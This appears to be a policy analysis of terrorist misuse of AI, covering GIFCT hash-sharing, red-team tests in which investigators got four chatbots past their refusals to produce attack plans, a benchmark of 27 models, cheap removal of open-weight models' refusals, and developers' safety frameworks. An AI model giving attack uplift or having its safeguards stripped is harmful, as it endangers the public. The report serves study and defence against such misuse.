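The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) began in 2017 with four member companies. It runs a database that helps platforms recognise terrorist images and videos that another platform has already found. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A platform finds terrorist content and converts it into a hash, a number that works as a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the content from the hash.
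2. If the content meets GIFCT's criteria, the platform adds the hash to the shared database without any information about the user.
3. When somebody uploads a file to another platform, that platform calculates the file's hash and compares it with the database.
4. If the hashes match, the second platform sends the file for human review and decides what to do under its own rules.

With the simplest kind of hash, changing one pixel produces a completely different number. Other kinds give similar images similar numbers, so a platform can recognise cropped or compressed copies. Accepting looser matches catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated images.

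At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes for roughly 408,000 distinct items, or about six per item, presumably because many items circulate in several versions. Nearly 120,000 of the hashes came from one incident, the filmed killing of a man in Udaipur, India, in June 2022. So altered copies were already a problem before generative AI became widely available.

When attackers film their own violence, GIFCT can activate an emergency procedure that lets members share hashes of the footage. It did so twice in 2025. GIFCT's *News & Updates* page lists four more activations between May and mid-September 2026, and GIFCT announced another two by 21 September. The incident procedures it introduced in September 2025 may account for some of that increase. GIFCT says concern about AI-generated content around attacks helped shape these procedures, which include a category for attacks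 where the facts are especially unclear. It used that category six times in 2025.

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, five of which provided AI services. Anthropic joined that year, and Google, Meta and Microsoft are also members. Heath writes that nearly all AI labs or their parent companies have joined. X, a founding member whose owner also develops Grok, left in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Christchurch Call, a separate pledge by governments and companies to act against terrorist content online, in November 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023).

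An AI developer can belong to GIFCT without checking its models' output against the group's hash database. GIFCT says the members that use the database, or are preparing to, mostly deal with content that users upload. It names Google, Meta and Microsoft among these members, but not Anthropic.

### Finding content that nobody has seen before

A hash can identify a copy only after somebody has found an earlier version, so a new AI-generated video matches nothing in the database when it first appears. Once a platform has found the video, it can use the hash to block reposts. Hashing still helps against a fake that millions of people share, but not against a supporter who makes a new cartoon each time a platform deletes the last one.

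Platforms therefore also use software that looks for features of terrorist content instead of matching known files. Saltman and Gilmour describe tools that recognise a group's logo, classify text by its wording and context, or detect banned users who return under another name. *Create, Share, and Support* (2026), published by GIFCT's academic research network, GNET, describes how Islamic State supporters use CapCut, a consumer video-editing app, to make "no-brand" propaganda. These videos have no group logo for logo-recognition tools to detect.

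Terrorist content is also so rare that even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent posts. Suppose that users upload 100 million videos a day to a platform and 1,000 of them are terrorist propaganda. A classifier catches 95% of the propaganda and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else. These are invented figures, but they show the problem:

| Invented case | Videos a day | Videos the classifier flags |
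|---|---|---|
| Terrorist propaganda | 1,000 | 950 |
| Everything else | 99,999,000 | about 100,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged videos are propaganda. The platform can pay people to check 100,000 videos a day, delete many innocent ones automatically, or make the classifier less sensitive and miss more propaganda.

Heath proposes that AI companies, platforms and governments share information about how terrorists misuse AI models, including the patterns of requests they use to get around safeguards. This could help developers stop some propaganda before anyone publishes it, but companies would have to share enough detail to be useful without exposing innocent users' conversations. He also wants better provenance tools, which record where media came from. A developer can build these tools into its own products, but cannot force someone running an open-weight model to keep them.

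GIFCT planned to explore sharing other kinds of information in 2026, including audio, web links and the ways people move between platforms. Its AI working group warns that such measures can rarely prevent determined misuse, and that models without safeguards can undermine the precautions other developers take.

### Free expression

Efforts to remove propaganda can also remove journalism, satire and evidence of crimes. In 2017, YouTube's automated systems deleted thousands of videos that activists had posted to document the war in Syria. AI-made cartoons are similarly hard to judge, because one that mocks the Islamic State may contain the same flag and costumes as one that celebrates it. A database shared between companies could spread one company's mistake to many others, and legal deadlines for removing terrorist content give companies a reason to delete material before checking it.

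GIFCT replies that adding a hash to the database does not remove anything from another member's platform. Each company makes its own decision, must let users appeal, and can dispute a hash in the database. The criteria are meant to cover only severe content on which members broadly agree. According to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT also commissioned outside experts to recommend ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and said it would adopt their recommendations during 2025.

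The reply is only partly convincing. By the end of 2025, members had given feedback on about 2% of hashes. Most of it agreed with the labels, but members may not have checked the other hashes. About three-quarters of the behavioural labels in the database are for glorifying terrorist acts, a category that often requires a judgement about context. Only about 8% are for recruitment, instructions or credible threats of an imminent attack.

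Platforms can most easily justify removing footage that attackers film to publicise their killings, although journalists and investigators may still need copies. Removing ambiguous memes is harder to justify because the evidence of harm is weak and mistakes are more likely. Platforms could instead stop recommending these memes but leave them available to people who search for them. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, has warned that recommendation algorithms can lead people from memes and fan videos to more explicit propaganda, La Tercera reports. Limiting recommendations would address that concern while removing less lawful speech.

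## How well do AI models refuse to help plan attacks?

In 2026, US government investigators got usable attack information from all four consumer chatbots they tested, although each resisted at some point. That summer, Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 AI models with single questions, and the models refused outright 57% of the time. Both tests show what models will provide, but estimating risk also requires knowing what users do after a refusal and what they could have found without AI.

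### The US government's covert test

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without the companies' knowledge. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO chose the four using survey and web-traffic data. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to a scenario about an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm.

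In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released on 18 November, GAO (2026) reported that each platform it tested produced usable information in under 12 hours. The platforms had refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators bypassed these safeguards. GAO did not publish its prompts or reveal which platform had produced which plan.

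FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes two drone attacks in the grid scenario, but GAO's table of results lists one plan using a drone and one using firearms. The firearms plan is closer to what extremists already attempt, since the neo-Nazis police arrested in 2023 had planned to shoot at substations around Baltimore.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said a bomb squad commander had confirmed that a device would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. The plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date that did not match the intended event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular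 AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. Investigators changed some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. They assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, a lower bar than whether the attack would succeed.

### What the companies disputed

Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary web searches. IBTimes UK reports that GAO agreed such a comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any time saved was outside the scope of its work. The missing comparison weakens GAO's claim that the platforms produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", because GAO did not time anyone doing the same work with a search engine. GAO also acknowledged that the information was not new. An uplift trial like Hong and colleagues' could show how much time the chatbots saved.

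Anthropic also said that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that they did not support comparisons between platforms. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed. Each platform was tested only once, and the tests used two different scenarios, so the results cannot be used to rank the four companies. But the investigators succeeded in all four tests, which is still evidence about the safeguards as a group. If safeguards stopped investigators like these half the time, and the tests were independent, all four would fail in only one of 16 such exercises on average. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that, in spring 2026, consumer chatbots did not usually stop a skilled and persistent person.

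OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what came from investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. This may be the hardest objection to answer. The investigators did draw on outside sources and their own experience when they assembled the plans. GAO pointed to the description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack. Even if true, this does not settle how much of the plans came from ChatGPT. The difference matters because a novice may not notice a wrong answer and ask again, as a professional investigator can.

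OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said that the newer model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. According to FedScoop, GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts behind the three earlier responses that OpenAI considered to have broken its policies. GAO's report contains no independent check of these results. Even if they are accurate, they don't show how the new model would respond if a user tried something else after a refusal, because OpenAI reused prompts that investigators had written in response to the old model.

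Google pointed out that the tests involved earlier models, and all four companies said they had since improved their safeguards. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said GAO had used paid American accounts. The company considers these lower risk than free or foreign accounts and moderates them differently, so the result may not apply to every Grok user. But terrorists can also pay for accounts, and former Boko Haram members say their group did.

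Some safeguards took effect too late to matter in the test. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Deleting an answer does little once the user has read it, though a suspension could still interrupt a real plot that takes weeks to prepare.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

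Tech Against Terrorism released its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026, calling it the first test built specifically for terrorist and violent extremist misuse. Tech Against Terrorism paid for the work itself, according to its press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*. The organisation's director, Adam Hadley (2026), describes the method in *Guardrails Under Test*.

The team listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them in this first run. It collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Of these models, 23 were open-weight and four were closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's own service. Each request was a single written question with no follow-up, and the testers did not try to bypass refusals. Every request was harmful, so "compliance" in the results means helping with terrorism or violent extremism.

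The grading covers two separate things:

1. **Willingness.** Did the model refuse or comply? Full refusals made up 57% of responses. Another 15% were "hedged compliance", in which the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. A grader who looked only for a warning would wrongly count these as refusals.
2. **Usefulness.** Did the answer add anything to what a person could find online? The team ran automated web searches for the same request, gathered what a competent person would have found in a similar time, and graded the difference. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, it also considered accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer is no help.

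About a third of responses gave meaningful uplift on this measure, though those responses may not have been spread evenly across models. A larger share of the models, 15 of 27, gave at least one answer about CBRNE weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online, and nine of those 15 gave accurate, usable instructions.

The sample also included two models whose safety training third parties had deliberately removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of questions, excluding these two would raise the refusal rate to about 61% for the other 25 and lower the share of responses with uplift from a third to no less than 28%. The altered models therefore explain only a small part of the overall result.

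Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley infers that developers built safeguards for the questions they expected. That seems plausible, but some requests about avoiding detection also closely resemble ordinary privacy questions, so they are harder to refuse without turning away harmless users.

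Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. These rankings are tentative because they are based on few responses per model. The 27 models gave nearly 2,500 responses, or about 90 each, which is only three or four for each of the 26 kinds of misuse. One or two different answers could change how a model appears to perform on any one kind.

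Hadley calls all the figures lower bounds because users rarely give up after one refusal. This is a good argument for the willingness figures, since a persistent user would probably get more answers. It is less convincing for the uplift figures. The benchmark measures whether an answer contains more than a web search would find, so a poor search would make the answer look more useful than it is. Nobody tried to carry out a plan with and without the answer, so "uplift" here means extra information, which may or may not improve an attacker's chance of success.

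### Earlier tests

In 2024, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, published a study that tested chatbots with 2,250 terrorism-related requests. The requests covered emotional or polarising content, disinformation, recruitment, tactical learning and attack planning. The researchers bypassed safeguards on several models. Developers have since replaced those models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

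Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025), in *XGUARD*, built on that study and merged its first two activities into a single propaganda category. They wrote 3,840 prompts and tested six small open-weight models. Instead of marking each answer safe or unsafe, they used five levels:

| Level | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Refused completely |
| 1 | Wrote something ambiguous or suspicious, with no clear extremist ideology |
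| 2 | Expressed sympathy for extremist views |
| 3 | Promoted or justified violence |
| 4 | Helped with recruitment, logistics or attack planning |

The share of prompts that produced extremist content ranged from 3% for Llama 3 to 97% for Gemma. Most of Gemma's output was at levels 2 and 3, so the 97% does not mean it nearly always helped plan an attack. Llama 3's score may be too low, because the researchers used the same model to detect extremist content and it may have judged its own answers leniently. Their process for sorting outputs by type, such as propaganda or recruitment, classified only 28% to 51% of them correctly.

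Abishethvarman and colleagues also tried extra safety training on the other five models. It made two safer, but the share of extremist answers rose for the other three, including from 58% to 95% for Llama 2. Developers therefore need to test a model again after adding a safeguard.

| Test | Design | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point, 2024 | 2,250 requests covering five kinds of activity | Whether researchers could bypass safeguards | They did so on several models |
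| Abishethvarman and colleagues, 2025 | 3,840 prompts, six small open-weight models | Share of prompts producing extremist content, and its severity | 3% to 97%, depending on the model |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | Nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, one question at a time | Refusals, and information beyond a web search | 57% full refusals; about a third gave uplift |
| GAO, spring 2026 | Four consumer platforms, one scenario each, under 12 hours of testing per platform | Whether investigators obtained usable attack information | Four out of four |

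These results come from tests that used different models, prompts and definitions of failure. Any of these differences could explain a rise or fall from one row to the next, so the results do not form a trend. To measure a trend, testers would need to put the same questions to each new generation of models and keep some secret so that developers could not train on them.

### Why a refusal rate is not a measure of risk

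A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses individual requests, but an attacker can keep asking. Suppose someone needs five pieces of information from a model that refuses 57% of the time. With one attempt at each, the chance of getting all five is about 1.5% (0.43⁵). With ten attempts at each, it is about 98%. The calculation assumes that every attempt is independent, which is unrealistic because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. Still, a model with this refusal rate can stop nearly everyone who asks each question only once, yet merely delay people who persist.

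FedScoop reports Walsh's account of GAO's discussions with one company about more than 300 test prompts. The company's representatives said that about a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something safer. By that count, the safeguards worked almost every time. The investigators still got the information they wanted, because an attacker needs only a few harmful answers.

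The rate also depends on the questions. Tech Against Terrorism wrote three versions of each request, all with the same technical content, and models complied with 17% of requests in one version and 42% in another. Testers could therefore change a model's overall score considerably by using more of one version. Similarly, a benchmark with many questions about explosives would make models look safer than one with many questions about avoiding detection.

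A model that refuses more dangerous requests can still give more useful help, because refusal rates measure willingness to answer, not ability to help. In an invented example, two models each receive 1,000 dangerous requests. The first refuses 900 and gives useful help in 80 of its 100 answers. The second, a weaker model, refuses only 600, but just 20 of its 400 answers are useful. The first model therefore gives useful help four times as often, despite its higher refusal rate. For this reason, Hadley wants testers to report willingness and uplift separately.

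A test made up only of harmful requests also can't detect a model that refuses too much. A model that refused every question would score 100% but be useless to a nurse asking about chemical burns or a police officer writing a training exercise. Developers have to keep such people as customers, so they also need to measure wrongful refusals.

Finally, refusal rates don't show what attackers do after a model refuses. A refusal may change very little if they can get the same help from another chatbot, a website or an accomplice. It could also discourage someone who was hesitating, but none of these tests measured that.

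An uplift trial of attack planning would be more informative. Experts would grade the plans without knowing who had used AI, and testers would record how long each person took and how many gave up. The testers would need to keep the plans secret.

### Open-weight models

Refusals offer the least protection in open-weight models, because people who download the models can remove the refusals. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, suspend an account, correct a weakness for every user at once or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do any of this to copies that people have already downloaded.

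Removing a model's tendency to refuse, which specialists call "abliteration", can be cheap. Hadley cites researchers who spent less than $200 to cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1%. Users don't need the skill to do this themselves, because other people share altered models on the same public sites as the originals. The two altered models in Hadley's benchmark came from such sites.

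*Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by the security company Cisco Talos of how hackers use AI, describes an attacker who abandoned a model with restrictions for an uncensored version, which completed the task. This is direct evidence that a refusal can lead a user to switch models, but the attacker was a cyberattacker and not a known terrorist, and one case does not show how common this is.

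Altered models with compliance rates of 89% and 100% may still be bad at planning attacks. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, and smaller models are generally less capable anyway. The largest models are hard to run. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs far more computing power than an individual has at home. Researchers have removed refusals from its one-trillion-parameter predecessor, Kimi K2, but it is not publicly known whether the same can be done to the newest and largest models.

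Hadley argues that stripped models suit terrorists well because they are accessible, cheap, simple and hard to detect. Sceptics list similar qualities when they explain which technologies terrorists adopt. However, his description combines smaller, weaker models that are cheap and simple to run at home with models close to the frontier, which need expensive hardware. A terrorist could instead pay a company to run a large stripped model, but that company could keep records and cut off access.

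### Should anyone act where models are distributed?

Hadley proposes that developers try to remove their own models' safeguards before release and publish the results. If the safeguards come off easily and the model is highly capable, he suggests a controlled release or no release. He also wants the sites that host models, and the companies that run them for customers, to accept some responsibility. Those companies could, for example, make proportionate checks on customers who use models at scale after their safeguards have been removed.

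The main argument for acting before release is that the developer loses control afterward. Hadley also estimates that a competent team would need only a few weeks to test whether the safeguards on a frontier open-weight model can be removed. He knows of no developer that has published such a test for a major open-weight release.

*AI Security Policy*, by contrast, argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical because existing open models are powerful enough for many harmful purposes. Restrictions in one country may also just move downloads to another. Governments should therefore concentrate on limiting the harm that follows misuse. For terrorism, that would mean controlling explosive precursors and DNA orders, and defending computer networks better.

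They would also burden legitimate users. Businesses and governments choose open-weight models to save money, keep data private and avoid depending on a foreign company. Safety researchers use altered models to learn what an attacker could do with them. Hadley himself opposes a general ban and says open models are among the most valuable developments in the field. He would prefer developers to build refusal so deeply into a model that removing it also destroys the model's abilities, but says no open-weight developer has convincingly demonstrated this in public.

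The case for restricting models whose refusals have been removed is stronger for large models than for small ones. Small ones are already on many people's computers, so deleting them from a public site would mostly hinder people who had not yet downloaded them. Large ones need data-centre hardware, so relatively few companies can run them for the public, and governments have a realistic chance of getting those companies to check their customers. That protection would weaken as smaller models improved. Testing by developers before release would still help, because governments and hosting companies would know, before anyone altered the models, which ones needed the checks.

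## Do AI developers assess terrorism as a risk in its own right?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind classify the risks of their models by type of harm, and none has a separate category for terrorism. Heath reported this in August 2026 after comparing the companies' frontier safety frameworks, usage policies and system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

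He runs Syntony, a start-up that turns red-teaming results into governance advice, and consults as a red teamer for OpenAI and Anthropic. He could gain if developers commissioned more terrorism tests, but he may also not want to offend his clients. These interests matter more for his recommendations than for his finding, which anyone can check against the published texts.

### What the three main frameworks cover

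OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing its models for three "tracked" dangers: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. Nuclear and radiological weapons are among five further "research" categories, which OpenAI is still studying, but explosives are on neither list.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from AI to the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning the same kind of attacker could not have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

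AI help with bombings could meet four of these criteria. The help would count as new if a chatbot let a novice build a bomb that only a trained organisation could build before. But bombings don't meet the severity criterion, since even the Oklahoma City bomb fell far short of thousands of deaths. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, are a rare exception.

OpenAI considers terrorism in one risk category, biology and chemistry, where it expects a model at the "High" level to increase the likelihood and frequency of "biological or chemical terror events by non-state actors". According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A chatbot that encouraged a hesitant attacker would therefore fall under those policies.

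The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage human interests, and one concerns automated research. None specifically covers cyberattacks, explosives, or radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a whole, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in a database of AI policies.

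Anthropic describes attackers in these thresholds by their skills and resources, not their motives, and specifies no number of deaths. By "catastrophic" risks it generally means existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, which seems an even higher bar than OpenAI's. Anthropic says it addresses lesser harms through its usage policy and other research. Its tests of drone-steering software, for example, concerned conventional weapons that none of the four thresholds covers.

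Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks" from highly capable models. According to the previous version, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum abilities a model would need for each. It calls these "critical capability levels". The levels describe a model's abilities, though the company's analysts may well imagine terrorists when they identify the routes to harm.

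Google DeepMind's misuse domains are CBRN weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of the 2025 version. Explosives are again missing, but DeepMind is the only one of the three companies to include both nuclear weapons and manipulation among its main categories. The manipulation category concerns large-scale harm, so it fits a mass propaganda campaign better than a chatbot that flatters one would-be assassin.

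In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added a second set of thresholds, "tracked capability levels", in some domains. The newsletter frontierrisk welcomed them in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but criticised the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

Heath is therefore right about all three companies, except that he describes AI developers as focusing on CBRNE, which includes explosives. None of the three lists explosives as a category, and OpenAI's mention of terror attacks, which he places under CBRNE, concerns biological and chemical ones. The gap is wider than he suggests because it includes explosives, which are among terrorists' most common weapons.

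### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, compared the safety policies of 12 companies. It listed Meta and Microsoft among those that had set conditions for halting development and said how often they would test their models. It did not list xAI for either, although xAI had rules on who is accountable and how it would update its policy. A policy without a testing schedule would fail the fifth question of the yardstick, whatever risks it covered.

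OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired its five criteria. Microsoft has agreed to let AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, examine its models for risks that include criminal misuse. Heath found no sign that those agreements treat extremism separately. Heath also found no standalone terrorism category in Microsoft's framework, even though Microsoft helped found GIFCT, the industry's counterterrorism forum.

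### A threshold in detail

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, which it abbreviates to CB-1 and CB-2, differ in who receives the help and what they make with it.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
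| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces one of the few hundred specialists they would otherwise have to recruit |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | Consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's plan | Filters on dangerous requests, vetted access for researchers, red teaming and protection against theft of the model | At least equally strong protections for more kinds of request, and advice to governments on early detection |

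For CB-2, the model must be able to replace the specialist throughout the process, from design and testing to release. Anthropic compares the team's chances with those the team would have had using the best AI models of 2023.

A lone attacker with a biology degree clearly fits CB-1. Aum Shinrikyo is harder to place because it had the money and educated recruits that Anthropic associates with CB-2, but used known agents such as sarin and anthrax. Read literally, neither threshold would cover a model that helped only trained scientists to make known weapons. Such a model is conceivable because experts can spot wrong answers that would mislead a novice.

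This gap could matter because, in Righetti's estimates, people with a PhD account for about 70% of expected attacks with a homemade virus when attackers have no AI help. If AI doubled their success in the laboratory and helped nobody else, the expected number of attacks would rise by about 70%. The gap has little practical effect for now because Anthropic's CB-1 protections are already in place and would hinder scientists as well as novices.

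Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026 and called the change a clarification. The older wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an automated record of changes to company policies. The revision may have made a practical difference, though, because helping a team is easier than replacing a world-leading specialist.

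The following month, in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. That judgement would have been harder to defend under the older wording, and it does not automatically apply to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) explains that these two are the same underlying model, but Fable has filters that block high-risk biology and cyber requests, while Mythos runs without some of them.

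### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI has two levels of cyberattack capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important software flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

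OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the model might meet that threshold, and in September the company classified it as Critical. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halting further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for Critical models.

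*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November include no new version, so the April 2025 text is still the best guide to the framework's categories.

Both levels mostly concern attacks on well-defended targets, which fits the threat from states and professional criminals. Terrorists can choose weakly defended targets instead, and models can already take over weakly defended networks in AISI's tests. A model could therefore be useful to terrorists before it met OpenAI's first condition for High.

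### System cards, usage policies and investigations

Developers address terrorism more in their everyday safety work than in their frameworks. Heath found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed extremism as a category in its forbidden-content tests and that Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentioned it as a red-teaming scenario. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash had no similar wording. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so his comparison describes practice in the summer of 2026.

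Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defined extremism in those cards, so any score is difficult to interpret. A high score might mean that the model refused to write slogans, or that it refused to help plan an attack. Abishethvarman and colleagues' five-level scale distinguishes between the two. Developers could make their scores much more informative by publishing a definition and reporting the two separately, without revealing any test questions.

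The usage policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each include a brief ban on terrorist activity. Such a ban gives a company grounds to close an account, but contains no estimate of how many users break it or what they gain. On 30 October, OpenAI announced more specific rules. ChatGPT will still discuss past mass attacks, but will be more reluctant to describe which weapons the attackers used and how they obtained them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* adds that ChatGPT may treat an innocent-looking question more cautiously if the user's recent conversations suggest violence. This rule fits how an attacker behaves better than a filter that judges each question separately.

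Companies come nearest to a threat assessment in their reports on users they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a fake research institute. It covers who the actors were, what they did with and without AI, and how much effect they had, which OpenAI judged to be small. The same structure would work well for a report on a terrorist plot. Anthropic's September threat report covers the Yemeni weapons cell in similar detail. According to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*, Anthropic also said that month that it had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported biological weapons development.

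Unlike the frameworks, these reports describe real people and their aims. But companies choose which cases to publish, so readers can't tell how many similar cases there were. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. The report will explain how the company detects and responds to possible violence, with data and anonymised examples. A single total for all violence would add little to what is known about terrorism. If the report counts terrorist plots separately from threats against a spouse or a school, it will be the first regular publication by a major AI developer to show how often the company finds such plots.

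### Who does the work

Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, gave evidence to the public inquiry into the Southport murders. Asked about the long list of attackers who had used ChatGPT, he said the number was unsurprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news summary. That is a fair point when comparing companies, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the number is acceptable, and a company with more users also has more plots to find.

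Brobst wants AI companies to employ terrorism experts alongside their CBRN specialists and, in Breaking Defense, also asks them to review risks by probability as well as size. Jonathan Hall, the British reviewer of terrorism legislation, has argued that developers concentrate on the benefits of AI and fail to think through how a terrorist would use it. According to OODA Loop, he believes they should design defences around the behaviour of a particular kind of person, such as a 15-year-old neo-Nazi.

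A GIFCT working group (2025) has drawn up shared practices for protecting AI products from terrorist exploitation. A company can adopt these practices without estimating its own risk.

### The developers against the yardstick

The table applies the six questions to what the three companies have published about terrorism, including material outside their frameworks.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
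|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a written assessment? | In part: biological and chemical attacks | In part: chemical and biological weapons | In part: CBRN, cyberattack and manipulation |
| Does it name terrorists and their intent? | "Non-state actors", without groups or aims | Skills and resources in the thresholds, real users in threat reports | No category for them |
| Does it cover AI? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
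| Does it estimate likelihood? | Expects more frequent attacks at High, with no figure | Promises a judgement of overall risk, not a probability | Promises a judgement of whether risk is acceptable |
| Is it repeated? | Tests with each major release, but reviews categories only "periodically" | Risk Report every three to six months | Three revisions since May 2024, on no fixed schedule |
| Does a decision depend on it? | Yes: release, and at Critical further development | Yes, though some steps depend on competitors | Yes: safeguards and possible halts |

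All three companies do well on the third and sixth questions, because they know what their models can do and have linked their test results to decisions. They do badly on the second and fourth, having published little about who would attack or how often. This is roughly what one would expect, since their tests are capability evaluations.

Anthropic has the firmest schedule. Its policy commits it to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and to explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated officer approve each report, such as the *Risk Report* (2026) from August. However, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. If a terrorism finding showed that one of those stronger measures was needed, Anthropic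 might therefore not adopt it until other companies agreed.

### Unpublished or non-existent?

A company may have a terrorism assessment that it keeps secret for good reason. Publishing which groups worry it, and which of its safeguards they had got past, would help those groups. OpenAI says any response to nuclear and radiological risks has to take account of classified information. It also keeps a threat model, a description of how harm could come about, for each category of risk it tracks. The published table only summarises these models, and the full versions may discuss particular terrorist organisations.

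Although the missing category is therefore good evidence about the companies' public commitments, it is only weak evidence about their private work. Heath is mostly careful here, saying that the lack of formal documents "raises questions" about how much assessment goes on. But public documents can't support his broader claim that there is little or no integrated threat assessment.

Companies could show whether they assess terrorism as a risk in its own right without publishing anything dangerous. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in a Risk Report, even when it cannot reveal the content, and to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. If it wrote a section on terrorism and redacted it, outsiders would at least see a labelled redaction. Anthropic also plans to have outside reviewers judge whether its redactions are reasonable. It requires an outside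 review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, asks for one, though a review the trust requests may stay private. A company with a confidential terrorism assessment could say so, give its date and name the official who acts on it. If a company declined to disclose even this, outsiders would have reason to suspect that it has no assessment.

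### Should terrorism be a separate category?

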